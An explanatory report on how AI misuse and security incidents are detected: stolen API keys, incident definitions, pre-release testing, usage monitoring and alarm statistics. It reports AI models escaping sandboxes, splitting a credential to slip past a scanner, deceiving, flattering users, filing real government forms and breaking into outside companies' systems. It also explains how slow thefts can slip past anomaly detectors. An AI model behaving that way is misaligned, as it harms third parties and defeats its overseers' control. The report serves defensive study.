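# How AI misuse and security incidents are detected in deployed systems

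## What counts as an incident and who is placed to notice it

AI incident detection means finding out that someone has misused an AI system or broken into it, or that the system has acted without authorisation. It borrows much of its practice from computer security, but the evidence tends to be more scattered. The company that runs the model, the customer, and people who have never used the system each hold part of it.

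In March 2026, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was running AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on a rented cloud machine. The web app that gave access to the agents had a flaw that silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the app, asked an agent for its API key (the secret string that lets software run a model on someone's account), and used the key for three weeks. METR (2026) estimates that the stolen usage was worth about $600,000.

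METR discovered the theft when it recognised that none of its own evaluations explained the increase in usage, which only METR could have known. There was no bill to reveal the theft, because the model's developer had given METR the credits for free. The usage figures were little help at first because METR runs very large evaluations, its staff were used to odd error messages about usage limits, and its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit those limits. The developer received the thief's prompts, and any it kept would have shown what the thief wanted the model for, but not necessarily that the thief had no right to use the account. The rented machine held traces of how the thief got in.

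A startup of three developers in Mexico had nearly the reverse experience a month earlier. According to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*, someone ran up $82,314 in two days on the company's key for Gemini, Google's model. The startup normally spent about $180 a month, so the charges equaled about 38 years of its usual spending, an increase large enough to recognize as abnormal without a monitoring system.

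### Three kinds of incident

For detection, it helps to define an incident broadly, as a harmful or potentially harmful event in which someone misuses an AI system, someone breaks into it, or the system acts without authorisation. These three kinds of event leave traces in different places.

Misuse means using an AI system for a harmful purpose that its provider forbids. The provider is the company that develops a model and serves it to others. A customer with a genuine, paid-up account can still misuse the system through what they ask it to do. In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers' use of generative models had reached an "industrial-scale" level. The group based this partly on Gemini and partly on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, so it could draw on both a provider's view of its own model and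 what responders find when they investigate attacks on victims.

In a breach, someone gets into an AI account or system that belongs to someone else. The model may be working as designed, since it responds to anyone who has the key. The METR theft was a type of breach that security companies call LLMjacking, which means running models at someone else's expense.

A model can take unauthorised action without anyone intending harm. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model being tested was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its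 systems were never compromised.

An incident can belong to more than one kind. METR has not said what the person who stole its key did with three weeks of free model access. If the thief used it to write malicious software, the breach was also misuse, and a reviewer reading the prompts might have caught it without knowing the key was stolen.

### How the official definitions differ

Governments mostly draw the line more narrowly. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential danger. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set its wording beside the legal definitions. For the OECD, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly,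 to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list but a higher threshold. Any death counts, but other harm to health must be serious, as must harm to property or the environment. Disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The list does not name labour or intellectual property rights. The threshold is higher partly because a serious incident triggers a legal duty to notify the authorities within days, whereas the OECD's definition is a common vocabulary that countries may adapt.

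California's law for developers of the most capable models, California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), is narrower again. It lists four events that count as a "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
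- loss of control of a model, where this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the clause on deception covers events that have not yet hurt anyone, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Legislators amended the bill to limit certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York has since adopted California's definition.

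The METR theft would probably count as an incident under the OECD's definition, as harm to property. It would probably not count under the EU's, unless $600,000 of free credits is considered serious harm. It clearly would not count under California's, since the thief took no weights and the theft injured no one.

The OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards is less clear in practice than in its definitions. In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a software library for AI applications, and exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations. The OECD's public incident monitor, whose entries do not represent official OECD views, classed this as an incident. The explanation in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) treats the exposed credentials and "potential" unauthorised access as harm to property, but a stricter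 reader could have called the attack a hazard.

### A near miss that few had been looking for

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards, and its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, although OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. A model escaping into another company's systems is close to what people mean by loss of control, but the officials' answer follows from the California statute, whose loss-of-control clause applies only where someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

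After the case became known, other developers checked their own records and, according to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. METR also scanned its past evaluations for agents that had hacked third parties, and had found no evidence of any by the end of August. The other developers' logs had presumably contained the evidence for some time, but people had not previously regarded an escape from a test as something to search for.

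Legal wording doesn't explain all of this. Public alarm prompted the search, and a developer could have run it earlier using any definition it chose. But a company that designs its monitoring around what it must report will tend not to search for events it doesn't have to report. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries formally collect near misses as part of detection, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

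The case for narrow definitions is much stronger when deciding what to report than when deciding what to look for. Wider reporting duties mean more work for the companies that file reports and the officials who read them, and a regulator with thousands of trivial reports may miss the important one. But someone watching a system can't know on the first day whether harm will follow. METR's stolen key, for example, would have looked the same that day whether the thief meant to use it for something harmless or to write malware.

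California may change what counts as a reportable incident. In November 2026, after what the state described as dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, a state report recommended expanding safety incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### What each party holds

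Five parties may be able to notice an incident: the provider; the cloud host, which rents out the machines; the deployer, an organisation that builds a model into its own product or work; the user; and the outside victim, who may have no dealings with any of the others.

| Party | What it typically holds | What it typically lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Prompts, outputs and account records across many customers | The customer's intentions, and what happened after the output left its servers |
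| Cloud host | Bills, machine and network activity, records of who logged in | The content of prompts, where the customer runs its own copy of a model |
| Deployer | Its own application's logs, the permissions it gave its agents, knowledge of what its staff were meant to be doing | Any view of the same attacker at other companies |
| User | The conversation, and its effects on that person | The machinery behind the answer |
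| Outside victim | The harm itself, and the logs of its own systems | Often, any sign that an AI system was involved |

One organization can fill several of these roles. Google is both the provider and the cloud host for Gemini, and METR was both a deployer and the victim in the theft it suffered.

Misuse can also occur where no model provider is able to observe it. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's analysts suspect an allegedly China-linked group, UNC6508, of running open-weight models (models that anyone can download and operate) inside cloud systems it had broken into. If so, the group's prompts never pass through a commercial provider's monitoring, though the cloud host might notice the extra computing and the owner of the hijacked account might notice the cost.

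Even where a provider or deployer is present, it has only the records it chose to keep. Microsoft's security team notes that AI systems often log little and delete it early to protect privacy, which leaves investigators with less evidence of what a user saw or how an attacker manipulated the system. The team adds that many organisations have not set up their AI systems to detect signals such as a burst of user complaints or a change in the model's behaviour after an update, so they may first hear of an incident from social media or customers.

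Some harms leave almost nothing for the provider or deployer to find. Sidhu and colleagues argue that when the effects are spread thinly over many people, detection depends entirely on reports from those affected. They conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm.

### How to measure detection

A detection channel is the route by which an incident first becomes known to someone able to act on it. By this definition, an employee who sees a strange error message and ignores it has not detected anything. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026, which came to light through different channels. In one, a key theft, METR's own people noticed unexplained usage. In the other, in May, a tip-off warned METR that hackers were targeting it, and an independent security researcher separately reported a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data. METR found no sign that the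 hackers had discovered the flaw.

Time to detection is the time between the start of an incident and its discovery. METR's stolen key went undetected for roughly three weeks. A developer's forum post, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, describes a much faster detection. An intruder spent about $6,000 in some 40 minutes on a project that had been idle for months, and Google's automated systems suspended the project shortly afterwards.

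Such detection times are less precise than they look. The incident at METR could be said to have started when the login check failed, when the attacker took the key, or when the first stolen request went through. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's start, end and detection dates separately without formally defining them. An average time to detection also leaves out incidents that nobody has found, which have the longest times.

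Two further measures apply to a monitor that flags suspicious activity. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real incidents. The two sound alike and can come out very differently. Take an invented example with 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are real incidents:

- The monitor flags 90 of the 100 real incidents.
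- It has a false positive rate of 1%, so it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless sessions.
- That makes 1,089 flags, of which 90 are real. Precision is about 8%.

A monitor that wrongly flags only one harmless session in a hundred thus gives its reviewers eleven false alarms for every real incident. Reviewers can measure precision by checking the flagged cases. The ten missed incidents are much harder to count because nothing drew attention to them.

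### Four views on where to look

Some argue that problems are best caught before release. Testers attack the model and the developer fixes what they find, so some incidents never reach a customer. The usual reply is that real use produces failures no tester thought of.

A second view is that companies should watch usage and cost. A usage anomaly is a departure from an account's normal volume, cost, timing or pattern of requests, and a company can spot one without reading anyone's conversations. The METR theft shows both why this approach is promising and one way it can fail.

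Advocates of content monitoring reply that a careful criminal with a paid account may produce no anomaly, so they want people or software to review prompts, outputs and agents' actions. Classifiers do most of this review. They are models that sort text or activity into categories such as harmful and harmless.

The remaining view is that outsiders will keep finding incidents that insiders miss, so it should be easy for them to report what they find. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent escapes only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, California already runs a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents.

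Hardly anyone holds only one of these views. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers and recorded which practices each one explicitly describes. Eight describe bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), seven describe monitoring of users, and six describe monitoring of outputs. Nine of the eleven describe at least two of the practices in the survey. A company may do more or less than its framework describes.

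The dispute is over where to assign the next engineer, hour of reviewer time, or legal duty. The answer depends largely on who finds incidents first, whether a monitor can pick out rare incidents in very large logs, and which party can see incidents at all.

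## The case for finding problems before release

Of the four approaches, only testing before release can find a problem before it harms someone. Usage monitoring, content monitoring and outside reports all begin after something has gone wrong, such as when a thief has run up charges, a customer has asked for malware, or a company has found an intruder in its systems. Finding the weakness first gives the developer time to retrain the model, add a safeguard or hold it back. Sidhu and colleagues cite Shevlane and colleagues (2023) for the basic idea of testing a model under controlled conditions against the failures its developer anticipates.

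For open-weight models, testing before release may be the developer's only chance to catch problems. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or see what they ask it to do.

### What a tester can do that a monitor can't

Before release, testers can make every session an attack, and they know in advance what each one is for. Monitoring deployed systems means working with whatever traffic arrives, and most flags may be false alarms, as in the earlier example. Testing also doesn't require anyone to read customers' private conversations.

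Testers can also switch off a model's safeguards, which a company can't responsibly do in the version its customers use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes testing without safeguards as standard practice in cybersecurity evaluations. The classifiers that ship with a model block some of what it can do, so a test with them on partly measures the classifiers. With them off, the developer learns what an attacker could get from the model by getting around them.

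The results then help the developer decide which safeguards to build. In August 2026, OpenAI ran internal evaluations of Astra, a model it had not yet released, and concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its later safety overview of the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described further changes:

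- stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, whether a user or the model itself is the cause;
- stricter isolation of the model, and encryption of its saved copies;
- monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning;
- an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) that a model must pass before staff can use it.

One effect of the tests was more monitoring. People who favour testing before release can also support monitoring afterwards, and they can argue that the tests show how closely to monitor a model.

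Testing without safeguards can itself cause security incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cyber tests that were supposed to be offline but were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of testing that found problems before release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the model's release, planned for October, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model showed what the company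 regarded as high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back for further directions.

Both traits would make incidents harder to notice after release. A model that deceives users may misreport its actions, and one that exceeds its instructions may act on a system whose owner has never dealt with OpenAI. OpenAI had expected to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. If it had gone ahead, it would have relied partly on customers and the owners of outside systems to spot behaviour its researchers had already measured.

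Nobody can say which incidents OpenAI prevented by scrapping Astra 6.1. The decision's drawbacks for the company are better evidence that it took the results seriously. The news came out a day before its developer conference, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

Because of those same costs, Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. OpenAI chose well this time, but a private company has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and trailing competitors have even stronger ones. A test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, and at present that decision usually belongs to the company that stands to lose money.

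A good test can also find problems too late. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published findings on GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI had already released. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers.

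### Early access for the US government

The US federal government has also put effort into the period before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to design a voluntary framework by August 1. Developers could use it to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. They could also ask officials whether a model still in development was capable enough to fall under the framework.

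Officials are to set that threshold using a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI, a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already had voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for national security risks, including cyber and biological ones.

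Officials could use thirty days of expert access to find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, but not whether anyone later used it to do so.

### How much a clean result proves

If a model passes all 10,000 of a developer's tests, a calculation called the rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result.

Let p be the true chance that the model fails any one test. If the tests are independent of each other, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

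(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So:

p ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still have 30,000 failures a day.

| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures this allows in 100 million conversations |
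| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These figures are upper limits. The clean result is consistent with anything from zero to 30,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests, equal to three days of the service's entire traffic.

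The formula often understates the possible failure rate because tests overlap. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 scenarios are closer to 100 tests than to 10,000, and a system that passes 100 tests could still fail up to about 3% of the time. If the person or program checking the answers misses half of the failures, the upper bound for n tests also doubles, from 3/n to 6/n.

Testers can partly address this by attacking the model on purpose instead of sampling ordinary conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, so the service receives 100,000 attacks a day. If all 10,000 clean tests were attacks, the ceiling is about 30 successful attacks a day instead of 30,000.

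The improvement from testing before release depends on the testers' attacks resembling real ones. Real attackers keep changing their methods until one works, then reuse it and share it with others. A method that no tester tried could succeed thousands of times before the developer learns of it.

### When real use differs from the tests

The rule of three applies only to the kinds of situation that the testers sampled. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 1% of real conversations are of a kind no tester thought of, and that the model fails in a tenth of those. The model can then pass all 10,000 tests and still fail 100,000 times a day, more than three times the calculated ceiling. A million clean results from the same sort of test would lower that ceiling to 300 failures a day and make the developer more confident, but the actual number would still be 100,000.

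The main argument against relying on tests is that people will use a model in ways its testers did not foresee. Sidhu and colleagues add that deployment can also bring out new behaviour in the model and expose it to new attacks.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that this included "validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions".

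In its account of what went wrong with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that its offline evaluations, which it runs before a model reaches the public, generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which compare how users respond to the new and old versions, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no evaluation used to approve releases tracked it.

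OpenAI released a model update on April 25. Users complained that the model had become too eager to please, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, then rolled the update back three days after releasing it. It later called launching the update "the wrong call", according to FXStreet (2025).

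Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts' impressions. That seems right, though it's easier to see in hindsight. The A/B tests were badly suited to detecting this fault because people often enjoy agreement and flattery, so a test of whether they like a model will tend to reward both. The testers who felt uneasy were closer to the truth but had only a vague impression to weigh against favourable numbers. OpenAI also did not treat concerns about a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, though by the time of GPT-6.1 Astra it was willing to cancel a launch over deception.

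The GPT-4o episode was a fault in the model's behaviour rather than misuse, and it falls outside the three kinds of incident defined earlier. It is still evidence of how well tests would catch those incidents, because this fault was unusually easy to notice. It appeared in ordinary conversations with users who had good reason to complain, whereas a criminal who discovers an unforeseen use for a model will keep quiet about it.

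### Failures that take an hour to appear

Tests can also miss a failure because they are too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had built to work on its own for very long periods and had released only to some of its staff. The model often kept trying when it hit a restriction, whereas previous models would stop and return to the user.

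In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries.

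In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them as its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole credential. The model wrote, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed such behaviour. In a ten-minute test, the model would have stayed inside its sandbox. Checking each action separately would not have been enough either, because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence did something no one would have approved.

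OpenAI concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that developers should begin with limited, monitored use. Supporters of testing first could reasonably cite this case, since OpenAI found the problem before the public had access. But it did so by watching employees use the model for real work, which is closer to monitoring than to a planned test. A limited release combines testing and monitoring because the developer sees some of the variety of real use while it can still stop all use of the model.

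### Turning incidents into tests

Testers reply that a failure they miss once need not surprise them again. After an incident, the developer can recreate the conditions, test every later model under them and refuse to release any that fails.

OpenAI did this with its long-running model. It paused access, built new evaluations from the failures it had observed, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use. It saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it began restoring limited access. This suggests that the model had learned more than how to pass particular tests, although the trial was short, the group of users was restricted, and the new monitor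 may explain part of the result.

Anthropic built similar tests after its models carried out intrusions that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of. One was a deliberately misconfigured cybersecurity exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the real incidents, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

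Tests like this are good at catching a known failure when it returns in a new model. If the failure occurs in 30% of runs, a developer would not need many runs to catch it, because the chance of ten clean ones in a row is under 3%. Developers can also use these tests to compare successive models and check whether a change in training has helped.

It's harder to use such a test to predict what a model will do outside it. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on a real network, or they might wrongly assume that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results generalise.

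Testing a model's behaviour cannot prevent some incidents. An ordinary security test might have found the faulty login check that led to the METR theft, but the theft would still have been possible if the model had scored perfectly on every alignment test. Misuse can be just as hard to test for when it depends on the user's purpose, because a software owner and an attacker may use identical words to ask a model to find weaknesses in the software.

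A developer can also only build these tests from incidents it knows about. OpenAI learned about GPT-4o's flattery from users, and about the long-running model's persistence by monitoring how its own staff used the model.

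## The case for watching usage and cost

A provider that charges for its models has to count what each account uses. It has these counts even for customers whose conversations it doesn't keep, and its staff can search the usage counts for signs of theft without reading any conversations.

Watching usage and cost is most useful against thieves, because a thief with a working key looks like a paying customer and may send only harmless prompts. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), from Sysdig, the security company that coined the term, describes a student at a Russian university who used stolen cloud credentials to get Claude's help with a degree project, a chatbot that would tell students their timetables and grades. A reviewer looking for dangerous requests would have had no reason to flag this one, but the owner of the credentials could still have noticed a charge for work that nobody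 at the company had done.

Thieves also find usage records harder to get rid of. Sysdig watched some of them use Bedrock, a service that rents out models through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. They switched off the log that stores prompts and responses, but a separate log kept recording each request and the model it called. The traffic in such records can be very uneven. Over several months in 2024, Sysdig typically counted hundreds of stolen requests a day, but on July 11 it counted 61,000 in three hours.

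### From a stolen key to someone else's bill

LLMjacking usually starts with a search for exposed keys. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), thieves constantly comb public code, mobile apps, websites and chatbots for them. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for secrets. Other criminals set up websites offering cheap access to well-known models, then infect visitors with software that collects their login details.

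The thieves then check which keys work and what those keys give access to. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes one operation that did the same with unprotected AI servers. Bots scanned the internet for the servers, and a second group of machines tested the ones they found, on average two to eight hours after a public scan. A marketplace called silver.inc then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40–60%.

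Stolen keys stop working once they reach their limits or their owners cancel them, so brokers keep supplying resellers with new ones. Sysdig found that about 95% of the prompts it examined in 2024 were for role-playing, and that some buyers lived in countries under sanctions or had been banned by their provider. Anthropic's more recent cases include hackers who use a victim's key to run their attacks. In each case, the charges go to the key's owner.

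Sysdig's best-known estimate of those charges, from May 2024, is about $46,000 a day. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes it as a modelled worst case. Sysdig raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day within months, as more expensive models came out. Actual thefts have since exceeded both figures.

### How the victims of 2026 found out

Rosada (2026), in *By the time the invoice arrives, it's too late*, describes two thefts from Google Cloud customers. Rosada works for FOTC, which resells Google's services and built a cost monitor between the two incidents, so the account, though unusually frank, is partly an advertisement.

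The first victim was a large technology group that used Google Cloud only for minor systems and spent about $500 a month on it. In May 2026, while its engineers were all at an event the company was co-hosting, someone found a leaked key to an old service account (a login meant for software rather than a person), gave the account wider permissions and used it to run Gemini. The bill for three days was €500,960, of which about €292,000 came on the first day.

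Google sent the first budget alert on day one, but the amount in it looked harmless, and the people who should have read it were on stage. The company responded on day four, so the prompt alert did not lead to early detection.

The second victim was a small app studio that normally spent about $20 a day. A developer clicked on a sponsored search result and installed a fake copy of a popular tool, which stole a logged-in session. On July 4 the thief's script used the session to create 28 keys in just over three minutes. The thief first used the keys to access Gemini twelve days later, at 13:45 on July 16.

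FOTC's monitor raised the alarm at 4:30 the next morning, when it received the first billing data for the day. FOTC had no permission to block anything in the studio's account, so it could only pass on the warning. The studio's team cut off the traffic at about 8:20. The theft cost almost $34,000, and if the charges built up at a steady rate, about four-fifths of them came before the alarm.

Monitoring costs would have revealed nothing during the twelve quiet days. But the burst of new keys on July 4 was unusual for the account, and someone watching for unusual activity could have caught the thief before the first charge.

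Smaller customers have had less help. A post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), describes a $14,000 bill at a family tyre shop in Brazil. An API key set up for Google Maps had gained access to Gemini without warning. The billing data took ten hours to appear, and the family received only an automated notice about suspicious activity.

These cases probably make usage monitoring look better than it is, because people write about bills that shock them and have no reason to write about a thief who takes $20 a month from a busy company.

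### Where to set the alarm

The simplest alarm is a fixed limit. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a monthly limit that a customer sets for one service in one project. Google emails the customer at 50%, 80% and 100% of that amount, then automatically pauses the service for the rest of the month. A cap of $1,000 would have suited the technology group, and a thief spending €292,000 a day would have reached it in about five minutes.

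A spending cap suits an account with small, steady costs. A company with large, irregular bills has to set the cap high enough to allow for legitimate use, which also lets a thief spend more before reaching it. If legitimate use reaches the cap, the customer's product stops working. Google's cap is also unavailable to customers who buy through a reseller, and if a customer lifts it by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.

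The alternative is to compare each account with its own past, usually by using the standard deviation, which measures how far daily spending typically strays from its average. The choice of comparison period also matters. AWS (2025) changed its detector to compare the latest 24 hours with the same hours on earlier days. Previously, it compared an unfinished day with complete ones, which delayed warnings and made less allowance for accounts that are busier in the morning than in the evening.

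Suppose an account spends $50 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $10. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off when a day's spending passes $80. A thief who adds $25 a day brings the average to $75, so the alarm stays silent on most days.

A cumulative sum test catches this sort of theft by adding up small excesses over time. Each day it takes the spending, subtracts the normal $50 and an allowance of $5 for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total. The total never falls below zero. If x is the day's spending and S is the total:

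new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + x − 50 − 5)

The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold, here $50. On an ordinary day the sum inside the brackets tends to fall by $5, so S stays near zero. With the thief at work it rises by $20 a day:

- Day one: 0 + 75 − 55 = 20
- Day two: 20 + 75 − 55 = 40
- Day three: 40 + 75 − 55 = 60, and the alarm goes off.

Real spending isn't that smooth, and this matters to the comparison. If it varies along a bell curve, a day that averages $75 has about a 31% chance of passing $80 by luck. The simple alarm therefore also takes about three days on average to catch this thief. The cumulative sum earns its keep on smaller thefts:

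| Thief adds per day | Average wait with the $80 alarm | Average wait with the cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 44 days | 10 days |
| $15 | 15 days | 6 days |
| $25 | 3 days | 3 days |
| $40 | 1 day | 2 days |
| Nothing (a false alarm) | 2 years | 2.5 years |

The simple alarm detects a large theft sooner, so it makes sense to run both. The calculation assumes that one day's spending doesn't affect the next day's, which isn't true of a company that launches a product or closes for a holiday.

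### How a theft can become normal

A detector that keeps updating its idea of normal can learn the theft. In July, FOTC's monitor gave the first day of the app studio's theft a score of 842 standard deviations. The score for the second day was 1.1, although Rosada says the account was still burning $14,200 a day. (The article's own chart shows only about $650 for that day, so the amount is doubtful.)

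Detection collapses because one very expensive day raises the threshold for later alarms. If nine of the ten days in the detector's window cost $20 and one cost $33,250, the average is about $3,340 and the standard deviation about $9,970. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average will not go off until another day costs $33,250, as much as the worst day of the theft.

FOTC first tried leaving abnormal days out of the average. That failed because the second day's score was too low to count as abnormal, so the average included the theft from the third day on. The firm then changed how it handled alerts instead of how it calculated them. An alert now stays open at its original severity until several days pass without a new one, whatever the latest score.

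A cumulative sum has the same weakness if someone keeps recalculating the $50 baseline from recent days' spending. A thief could then raise the spending slowly enough that the baseline rises too.

### What a delay costs

A thief who spends $46,000 a day spends about $32 a minute. If the owner has already spent the usual $50 that day, the total passes $80 in under a minute. Either test would catch a theft that large as soon as it had the data, so the loss depends mostly on how late the data arrive.

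AWS's detector has a delay of up to 24 hours, according to its documentation. It runs about three times a day on cost data that may be a day old. Google's ordinary cost figures usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer.

Google has added faster tools for AI services, which work from estimated costs. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced spending caps in March. The caps take effect after about ten minutes, and the customer pays for whatever a thief spends in the meantime. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced early warnings and wider caps in July, twelve days after the theft from the app studio. The expected delay for those warnings is 20 to 40 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies*.

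| Tool | Delay | What a thief spends meanwhile at $46,000 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini API spending cap | About 10 minutes | $320 |
| Google's early warning for AI services | 20 to 40 minutes | $640 to $1,280 |
| FOTC's monitor in the July theft | About 15 hours | $28,000 |
| AWS's detector | Up to 24 hours | Up to $46,000 |

Only the cap stops the spending by itself. With the others, the loss grows until someone with permission to act reads the message. Even a warning that arrived after 40 minutes could have been too late for the idle project that lost about $6,000 in roughly that time.

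AWS's detector doesn't cover models from other companies that AWS sells through its marketplace, including Claude on Bedrock, and this is a bigger problem than its delay. Customers must set up a separate budget for those models. Sysdig based its $46,000 estimate on Claude, so a customer who turned on the detector and assumed it covered everything would get no warning of the kind of theft that gave LLMjacking its name.

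The detector also needs ten days of history before it can judge spending on a new service, and thieves often start with a service the account has never used. Sysdig saw them turn on models that the owner had never enabled, and the app studio had never used Gemini before the theft. FOTC's monitor, by contrast, treats heavy spending by an account with no history as one of the strongest signs of abuse.

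### Honest work that looks like theft

One of FOTC's customers suddenly spent 7.6 times its normal daily amount. The monitor raised an alert, an account manager asked the customer about it, and within minutes the customer confirmed that the spending came from a planned model training run. The manager silenced the alert for the rest of the day but kept critical alerts on.

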